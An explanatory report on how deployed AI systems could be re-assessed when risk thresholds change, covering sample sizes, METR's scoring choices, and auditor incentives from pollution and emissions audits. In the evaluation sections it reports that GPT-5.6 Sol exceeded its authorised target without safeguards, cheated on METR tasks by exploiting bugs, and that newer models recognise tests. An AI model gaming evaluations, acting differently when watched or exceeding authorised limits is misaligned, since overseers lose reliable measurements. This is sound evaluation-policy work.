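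A model that qualifies can avoid some of the Code's requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders. This makes sense for near-copies, since skilled assessors are scarce and a full assessment of each copy would probably reveal little. But the comparison measures only the difference between two models, so any error in the first model's assessment carries over to the second, even if the comparison is accurate.

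Suppose a provider tested model A in 2025 with poor prompts. The model completed 40% of the tasks in a test of dangerous biological skills, below the limit of 60%, but would have completed 65% with good prompts. In 2026, model B matches A's score on a quick benchmark. The provider correctly concludes that the two models are alike and clears B, even though both would exceed the limit with good prompts.

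Relying on one assessment for several similar models also leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. If five models share a dangerous capability and each assessment has a 10% chance of missing it, five independent assessments will all miss it once in 100,000 cases. If four of the models rely on the fifth's assessment, the capability goes undetected in all five in one case in ten. Repeating the same flawed test would help much less than independent assessments because its errors would tend to recur, so the benefit depends on using different methods or assessors.

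The Code partly deals with this problem. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. But someone must first discover the error, and the skipped assessments were among the most likely ways to do so. A reference model that went on sale before the Code appeared may never have been fully assessed, yet a provider can still rely on it to skip testing a new model.

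Outside the Code, developers also use evidence about one model to assess another. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested on its similarity to earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. Widespread use is useful evidence, but it is of little help in detecting behaviour that is rare or hard to notice. Similarity can also be a reason to keep strong safeguards. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

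The inference can also run from a newer model to older ones. In Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the claims about automating AI research covered Opus 4.6 and all less capable models. If the strongest model cannot automate research, weaker ones presumably cannot either. But *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey about use of the model was weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. This weakens the report's case for all the models it covered, though it does not show that any of them was dangerous.

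This inference works only for capabilities. An older model may be less capable than its successor but easier to misuse because its filters are weaker. In one of its Risk Reports, Anthropic discusses the risks from models under its basic ASL-2 protections separately from the risks from models under its stronger ASL-3 protections, which include real-time filters.

### A rating revised after the fact

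In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic changed an earlier conclusion about models already in use. Since May 2025, the company had deployed certain models with classifiers, which are filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters failed to run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The February report came out while those conversations were still unfiltered.

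*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, recounts that after disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Neither rating went above "low".

The first of these changes shows that a developer can revise a published conclusion about models in use and disclose an embarrassing reason. But the reason was a missing safeguard, which a capability test would not have revealed. The ratings also apply to kinds of threat, so a worse rating does not by itself show that a particular older model failed a new test or crossed a capability threshold.

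The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he first doubted the value of Anthropic's regular reports, but changed his mind because the August one disclosed a good deal of alarming information that the company could have withheld. He adds the condition that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst, which outsiders cannot easily check from the published version alone.

### The pause in work on Astra

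In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's "critical" capability level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

Astra was unreleased at the time, so this was not a re-test of a deployed system. The pause did not disconnect any customers or reduce existing sales of the model. It is evidence that a developer will accept some delay before a release, but little evidence of whether OpenAI would restrict a model that thousands of businesses were already using.

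### Commitments that developers loosened

A developer can also loosen the requirements its framework places on a model. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model that crossed a threshold needed both the next level of safeguards and a follow-up assessment before the company could deploy it under the ordinary procedure.

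Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't. Anthropic would still delay a model capable of automating AI research if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay such a model to match its competitors' precautions if it had strong evidence that all of them could make a strong case for safety. Version 3.1, from April, adds that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances.

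Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also presents the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

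In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that many people had made important decisions based on the old promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have written that into the policy. The commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

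Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible for new models, where a long pause could lose a company its place among the leaders, but less convincing for old ones. Restricting a two-year-old model for a month while engineers repaired its safeguards would cost revenue and annoy customers, but it would probably not slow the company's research much. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise for released models and made only the promise about new ones conditional. The policy does commit Anthropic to keeping its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Many of the company's other plans are in a public list of safety goals. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that these goals are not "hard commitments".

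In the same revision that widened its threshold, Meta loosened the responses its framework prescribes. The response to a critical risk changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models may now receive a high rating, but Meta can now release such a model if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

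Some revisions are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In February, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, which is stricter. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is harder than providing significant help. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

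In July, Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated AI research. It applies if AI progress becomes, or is likely to become, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Suppose the fastest sustained rate was 10 units a year, and progress without AI help has since slowed to 5. If AI tools bring it back to 10, they have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress.

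A competitor's actions can make a released model's risk acceptable. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, Google's model adds less to the total danger, even though it is no safer than before. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but if that argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

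## Designing a re-test that can detect a failure

A re-test is useful only if a system that exceeds the new threshold would probably fail it. A pass may reveal very little if the test has too few questions or is run on a version of the system that nobody uses. To avoid this, the assessor has to settle most of the design before testing begins.

### Fixing what is tested

The medicines system combines a trained model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), filters that block some answers, and perhaps a tool that looks up doses in a database. The assessor should record the exact version of each part, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and test the combination that hospitals actually receive. Without this record, a provider could submit a different model from the one in use, and even an honest provider might update the system during the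 test, leaving the assessor with results for two products. Settings may also vary between hospitals. If 20 of the 200 have turned off a filter, a pass with the filter on is no evidence about the answers their patients get.

For a capability threshold, the assessor usually needs results without the safeguards as well, since safeguards can fail or be missing. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to both the final version and a "railfree" one. Readers of published figures need to know which version produced them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a later model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in one test without production safeguards. That figure describes the model alone, and customers who used it with safeguards may have faced a much lower rate.

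Some products send certain requests to a fallback model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks, but the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing two models, but in a re-test it would leave out 7% of what users receive. With a limit of 0.1%, a few dangerous answers among the excluded cases could decide whether the system passes.

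The re-test should also include tools added since release. Suppose the provider has let the medicines system read patients' records. The system may now avoid some errors about allergies but make new ones by confusing two entries, so the old rate of 0.3% describes a product that hospitals no longer use. Running the test with and without the tool would show how much of any change is due to the tool. An old finding is easier to carry over if the tools are the same. METR extended its conclusions about GPT-5 to a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, partly because it saw no "risk-critical changes" in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it had access to.

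### Choosing the elicitation

For a capability threshold, the assessor should use the best prompts and tools available today, even if they did not exist at release. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR separates this work from the measurement. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes faults that make it fail for irrelevant reasons. It then runs the model on a larger test set, with six independent attempts at each task. Keeping the two sets separate prevents METR from adjusting its prompts to suit the test tasks. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget (an allowance of text) to finish.

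The medicines system needs a different kind of test because its threshold concerns errors in ordinary use. An expertly worded question might halve the error rate, but patients will not word their questions that way. The assessor should therefore use real questions, including confused and hostile ones, without rewording them.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

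### Writing the pass rule first

The assessor should write down the pass rule before the test, because once the results are in, everyone involved can see which reading of the rule would produce a pass. The rule should cover what makes an answer dangerous, who decides borderline cases, and what happens if a question is faulty. It should also limit refusals, since a system that told every patient to ask a pharmacist would give no dangerous answers but would be useless to the hospitals.

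The regulator must also decide whether a system passes or fails when the test result is inconclusive. The medicines system originally gave three dangerous answers in 1,000. A system exactly at the new 0.1% limit would give at least that many about 8% of the time, so the old result falls slightly short of the usual 95% standard for showing that the system exceeds the limit. It does not show that the system meets the limit either, since a true rate of nearly 0.8% could also produce it. The medicines system therefore stays in use if systems pass unless shown to be above the limit, but fails if they must be shown to be below it.

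The rule should also specify any extension of the test. Suppose the assessor planned 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers allowed, found one, and then agreed to ask about 1,740 more and pass the system if those were clean. A system exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions, or reporting only the best of several tests, would increase its chance of passing even more.

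### How many trials the new limit requires

Suppose a system gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance of no dangerous answers in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below a limit, the assessor needs enough questions that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

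Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The old limit of 1% therefore required about 300 trials with no failures, and the new limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

If the assessor keeps the old 300-question test, many systems with failure rates above the new limit will pass it. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, five times the limit, passes with probability 0.995^300, or about 22%.

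| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing a clean test of 300 | Chance of passing a clean test of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (meets the new limit) | 86% | 22% |
| 0.1% (exactly at the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 22% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 5% | Practically zero |

The longer test fails good systems too often. In the top row, a system with half the permitted error rate fails 78% of the time, because a single dangerous answer in 3,000 questions is enough to fail it. The assessor can allow some dangerous answers if it asks more questions. To keep the same 95% confidence, it needs about 4,700 questions to allow one dangerous answer and 6,300 to allow two. If it asked 17,000 questions and allowed up to ten dangerous answers, the same system, with its 0.05% error rate, would pass about 77% of the time, and a system exactly at the limit would still pass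 only 5% of the time.

If a pharmacist needs five minutes to mark each answer, 300 answers take 25 hours, 3,000 take 250 and 17,000 take about 1,400. A provider confident in its system may prefer to pay for the largest test, since a smaller one would probably fail a good product.

The formula also assumes that each trial adds new information. Asking 300 questions ten times each gives 3,000 answers, but a model often repeats the same success or mistake. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the medicines system were perfectly consistent, ten rounds of the same 300 questions would reveal no more than one round, and the upper bound would stay at 1%.

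A system can have a low overall error rate and still fail often on a small group of questions. Suppose 2% of questions concern doses for children, and the system answers 4% of those dangerously but makes no other errors. Its overall rate is 0.08%, which is within the limit. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 questions about children, and even if the system answered all 60 safely, the upper bound on its error rate for that group would be 5%. If the regulator wants the 0.1% limit to apply to children's doses specifically, the assessor needs about 3,000 questions on that topic alone.

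Marking errors matter more as the limit falls. If reviewers miss 30% of dangerous answers, 3,000 apparently clean answers lower the upper bound only to about 0.14%, and the assessor needs about 4,300 to make up for the missed answers. If reviewers wrongly mark one safe answer in 1,000 as dangerous, even a perfect system has only a 5% chance of a clean test on 3,000 answers. A second reviewer should therefore check every answer marked dangerous and a sample of those marked safe. METR similarly says it does not publish the length of task that models complete 99% of the time because the figure would require many more tasks and be much more sensitive to faulty ones.

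### Running the old and new tests side by side

If the assessor changes the questions as well as the limit, a worse result could mean that the system has deteriorated or that the new questions are harder. For example, a system might once have given dangerous answers to 0.3% of the old questions and now do so for 0.8% of the new ones. Running both tests on the current system helps separate these explanations.

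| Result on the old questions today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.3%, as at release | The new questions reveal failures that the old ones missed |
| 0.8% | The system has become worse |
| 0% | The system has improved on the old questions, or the questions have leaked |

The comparison needs large samples as well. With 1,000 questions in each test, rates of 0.3% and 0.8% mean three and eight dangerous answers, and chance could easily produce that gap. With 3,000 in each, the same rates mean nine and 24, a gap that chance is much less likely to produce. If the provider has kept a copy of the system as it was at release, the assessor can also run the new test on that copy to see whether it would have met the new limit then.

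The mix of tasks needs the same care, because changing it can change the score even when the system is the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing a certain kind of code. These agents would score 52% on a test split evenly between the two kinds of task, and 68% if four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring.

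METR has kept its older series of results on its website alongside the newer one. According to METR (2026), its January update enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using a statistical framework to combine many tests into one scale. Linking tests this way requires results from some models on more than one test, which is a good reason to run an old test once more before retiring it. But a scale of general ability cannot show whether the medicines system gives dangerous answers to fewer than one patient in 1,000.

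### Why scores from different years may not match

A model's score can change when the model has not. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need, and fits a curve to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

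Until March 2026, METR's calculation also penalised high values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, the curve therefore reached 50% at a longer task length than it should have. METR (2026) reports that correcting the mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. If a developer's threshold were 10 hours, a 20% cut would move a model that had scored 11 hours below it, to 8.8. Comparing an uncorrected score from February with a corrected one from April could also make a more capable new model look weaker than an old one.

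Other defensible choices make a similar difference. The table gives METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured by then.

| Method | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
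| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model credit for more successes surprisingly lowers its score. Without failures on very easy tasks, the fitted curve can fall more steeply, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The standard method would put the model on one side of a 10-hour threshold, and each of the alternatives would put it on the other. METR notes that such choices generally leave the result within its very wide confidence interval, and considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty.

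Trends seem to withstand these choices better than individual scores do. In a blog post titled *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves, on which a fixed threshold depends, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

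How an evaluator scores cheating can matter even more. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the model's 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards them, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Under a 24-hour threshold, the model would pass by the first method and fail by the other two.

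Counting a cheated attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the 95% interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three resulting values as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

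The assessor should therefore set a rule on cheating before the re-test starts and rescore the old results under the same rule. Where possible, the assessor should also close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. Even then, results from different years may differ if the prompts or the exact wording of a task changed, since METR believes that both can influence how often a model cheats.

### When a model outgrows the test

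A test can also become too easy. Ho and colleagues point out that two models can both score 100% and still differ greatly in ability. METR's suite was close to this point by early 2026. The Decoder notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, and that METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for setting an upper limit. To test whether a model exceeds a capability threshold, the assessor needs tasks above and below it.

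METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are often harder to mark because people have to judge the quality of the work. For one task, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Human specialists will probably have to design most of the harder tests for now, so those tests will be slow and expensive to replace.

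### Leaked questions

Test questions become less useful once they are public, because a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving these out changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 40% (last row of the table above). Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for the drop. METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of task. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model was trained on the public tasks.

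Leaked questions can make a model look more capable than it is, so an assessor applying a capability threshold may restrict it unnecessarily. In the medicines test, where the threshold is a limit on errors, a leak makes the system look safer. If 1,200 of the 3,000 questions have leaked and the system has learned the right answers to them, only the other 1,800 show how it handles new questions. Even if it makes no errors on those, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.17%, which is above the limit. The assessor should keep enough unpublished questions to meet the required sample size on their own, and replace any that the provider has seen.

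### Publishing the uncertainty

The published result should include the number of trials and failures, the range of failure rates consistent with those results, and the exact version tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best estimate of the model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the threshold were four hours, the best estimate alone would suggest a comfortable pass, even though the range extends to almost six hours.

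A result of zero also needs an upper bound based on the number of trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target 0% of the time in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. If the 0% came from 50 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 3,000 trials, the upper bound would be 0.1%. Both results would show a large improvement on 48%, but only the one from 3,000 trials would support a claim that the model meets a limit of 0.1%.

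Publishing the raw results also lets others recalculate the scores after a correction or under a different scoring rule. METR releases its analysis code and data, but ErnestScribbler needed more data to test whether stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, which could have biased the results. For the medicines system, the assessor could publish the marks for every answer and keep the unused questions secret for the next re-test.

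## Choosing who runs the re-test and who pays

In the medicines re-test, a pharmacist decides whether each answer is dangerous, and some answers will be borderline. If the pass rule allows no dangerous answers in 3,000, one lenient decision can keep the system on sale. So the result depends partly on who employs the pharmacist and whether that employer loses money when a system fails the re-test.

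### Four possible assessors

The provider can run the re-test itself or hire an auditor. Alternatively, the regulator can assign an auditor to the provider, or a public body can do the testing.

| Assessor | Access | Skill | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Complete | Knows the system best, but may overlook the same problems twice | Lowest | Loses sales if the system fails |
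| Auditor hired by the provider | Whatever the contract allows | Varies between firms | Provider pays, and may prefer a cheap audit | May lose the client |
| Auditor assigned by the regulator | Needs a legal right | Varies; needs a pool of qualified firms | Higher; a levy or public fund pays | Small if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Public body | Depends on its legal powers | May struggle to match company salaries | Taxpayers or a levy pay | May have approved the system itself |

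A provider can start re-testing at once because it already has the model's weights, the version without safeguards and the records of past failures. For monthly updates to a hiring tool, nobody else could test often enough at a reasonable price. Some companies separate the testers from the builders, as banks do when they review their own risk models, but both groups still work for a company that wants the system to pass. The medicines provider has €40 million of yearly profit at stake, and its own test result is least convincing when the score is close to the limit.

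An outside auditor did not build the system, but the provider can ask several firms how they would run the test and hire the one whose method suits the provider. If two of ten auditors have a reputation for leniency, the providers with the worst systems have the most reason to hire those two. Many of the most dangerous systems could then pass when they should fail, even though most auditors are careful.

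If the regulator assigns the auditor, the provider can't choose one. This works only if the auditor has a legal right of access, because the provider could otherwise refuse to give the safeguard-free version of the system to an auditor it did not want.

A public body does not risk losing a client, but it may have approved the system itself, and a better test method could show that the approval was a mistake. An official could avoid that embarrassment without falsifying anything, by postponing the test or treating an inconclusive result as a pass. Giving the re-test to an office that took no part in the approval, and setting the date and pass rule in advance, would reduce the temptation. The problem is smaller for most general-purpose models, since no public authority approved them before release.

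### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in western India shows how much the choice of assessor can change the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, which the researchers ran with the Gujarat state pollution regulator. The state's High Court had introduced outside audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution.

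The system had strict rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $500 at the time), while the work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported.

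The sample consisted of all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and placed 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
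- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

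| Measure | Plant chooses and pays | Assigned auditor, central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges' readings showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, but assigned auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

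Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants where the firm worked under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group, mostly because they released less water pollution. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11.

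The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties explain why the reductions were concentrated in those plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest audit, and an AI provider would have equally little reason to improve a system if failing a re-test had no consequences.

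About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were more likely to skip the audit under the old system. Changing the auditor's incentives does not help when a product is never submitted for audit.

### Why the changes depend on each other

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests the bonus helped. But this evidence is weaker than the main result because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

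Duflo and colleagues argue that no single change would have achieved much. Without repeat checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and do no extra work. Repeat checks alone give auditors weak incentives if plants still choose them, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients.

Some invented figures for the medicines system show how the changes work together. An auditor hired by the provider makes a profit of €100,000 a year and expects five more years of work if the system passes, so failing it would cost the auditor €500,000. A repeat check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a false clearance, which would cost the auditor a licence worth €2 million. The expected loss from passing a bad system is therefore €400,000, less than the €500,000 lost by failing it, so the auditor gains by passing it.

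If the regulator assigns auditors at random, the €500,000 no longer depends on the result, and the same repeat check makes honesty the better choice. The provider could still offer a bribe, but it would have to be worth more than €400,000.

### Private garages and New York's exhaust limits

Gujarat's pollution limits stayed the same during the experiment, but New York State tightened its exhaust limits on 1 April 2003 for cars already on the road. For cars built between 1983 and 1990, the hydrocarbon limit in the main test fell from 1.2 to 0.8 grams per mile, and the limit on nitrogen oxides also fell. Private garages did the testing, and owners could choose any licensed one.

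Pierce and Snyder (2012), in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, compared results from the three months before and after the change. They used only the first test that each garage reported for a car that year, so repairs after a failed test could not affect the figures.

| Result for cars built 1983–1990 | Before 1 April | After 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Within the new limits | 70.8% | 79.1% |
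| Within the old limits only | 14.5% | 5.9% |
| Above both | 14.7% | 15.0% |

If the garages had gone on reporting the same readings, the pass rate would have fallen from 85% to about 71% under the stricter limits. It fell only to 79%, so more than half of the cars expected to fail apparently got readings low enough to pass.

Pierce and Snyder conclude that inspectors probably manipulated many of the tests. The results shifted within the first hours of business on 1 April, which is too fast for ordinary repairs. Owners also had little reason to pay for repairs in advance, since a car that failed could have a free second test after being fixed. The rules allowed a garage to abort a test twice without reporting it, so an inspector could see that a car was about to fail and then make a temporary adjustment or substitute a cleaner car. This evidence is indirect because it comes from the pattern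 of results rather than from observing inspectors, and it does not identify which tests were false.

Garages had a financial reason to be lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at 11,423 New York facilities between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract customers by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer could bring in repair work worth more than $2,000 a year.

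Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each added competitor led the garage to pass about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The average garage had 1.6 such competitors and some had as many as 20, but each one made less difference than the last.

Facilities run by city governments, universities and other organisations to test only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby, which supports the explanation that garages feared losing customers. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors at random, but the link between competition and leniency held when they controlled for neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage.

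State supervision did not remove the problem. In 2010 New York's authorities made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Massachusetts re-tested some vehicles itself and found substantially higher emissions than private facilities had reported.

### Adapting these findings to AI

Like the garages, AI auditors can lose future business if they fail a client who wants a pass. An auditor that also sells compliance advice has even more to lose, as did the garages, which earned more from repairs than from tests. The New York results suggest that licensing more AI auditors could make leniency worse if providers choose among them. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation may matter more in a market with few auditors, but they add that, judging by recent American history, having few auditors is not enough to keep reports reliable.

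Repeat checks would be fairly cheap for the medicines system. Marking 17,000 answers takes about 1,400 hours, and having a second pharmacist re-mark a random fifth would add about 280. At €80 an hour, all the marking would cost about €136,000, less than 0.4% of the system's yearly profit.

Suppose the system gives 17 dangerous answers and the pass rule allows ten. To pass it, a dishonest auditor would have to mark at least seven of them as safe. The chance that the second pharmacist's random sample of one-fifth of the answers would include at least one of those seven is 1 − 0.8^7, or about 79%. One disagreement could be an honest difference of opinion, so the regulator would need to look for a pattern across several audits before punishing anyone.

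Assessments of dangerous capabilities are harder to check than pollution samples. Two samples from the same chimney should be similar, but two skilled teams can use different prompts and honestly reach different results. Paying assessors when their results agree could therefore encourage them to copy each other's methods. The regulator could instead have a second team try to get the system to show a dangerous capability that the first team failed to find, and pay that team a bonus if it succeeds.

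Another difficulty is that few organisations can test for the most dangerous capabilities, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, which made random assignment practical. Assessors also need time to learn how a provider's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when it has to learn a lot about each client. For an AI provider, a three-year assignment that neither side can end early would give the auditor longer to use what it learns and still prevent the provider from dismissing it over a bad result.

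### Who assesses AI developers now

Recent laws and pledges put outside assessors into AI companies, but most leave important choices to the company.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Does it reach older models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, annual audit from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Only through the developer's own framework |
| California, voluntary verification | Developer, from organisations the state certifies | Presumably the developer | Only if the developer asks |
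| EU, experts appointed by the AI Office | Commission | Presumably the Commission | Yes, but no fixed schedule |
| Embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026 | No legal rule | No legal rule | No legal rule |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government | Government | Undecided while the evaluation law is only a proposal |
| UK's AI Security Institute | Government | Government | Yes; it tested released models in July 2026 |

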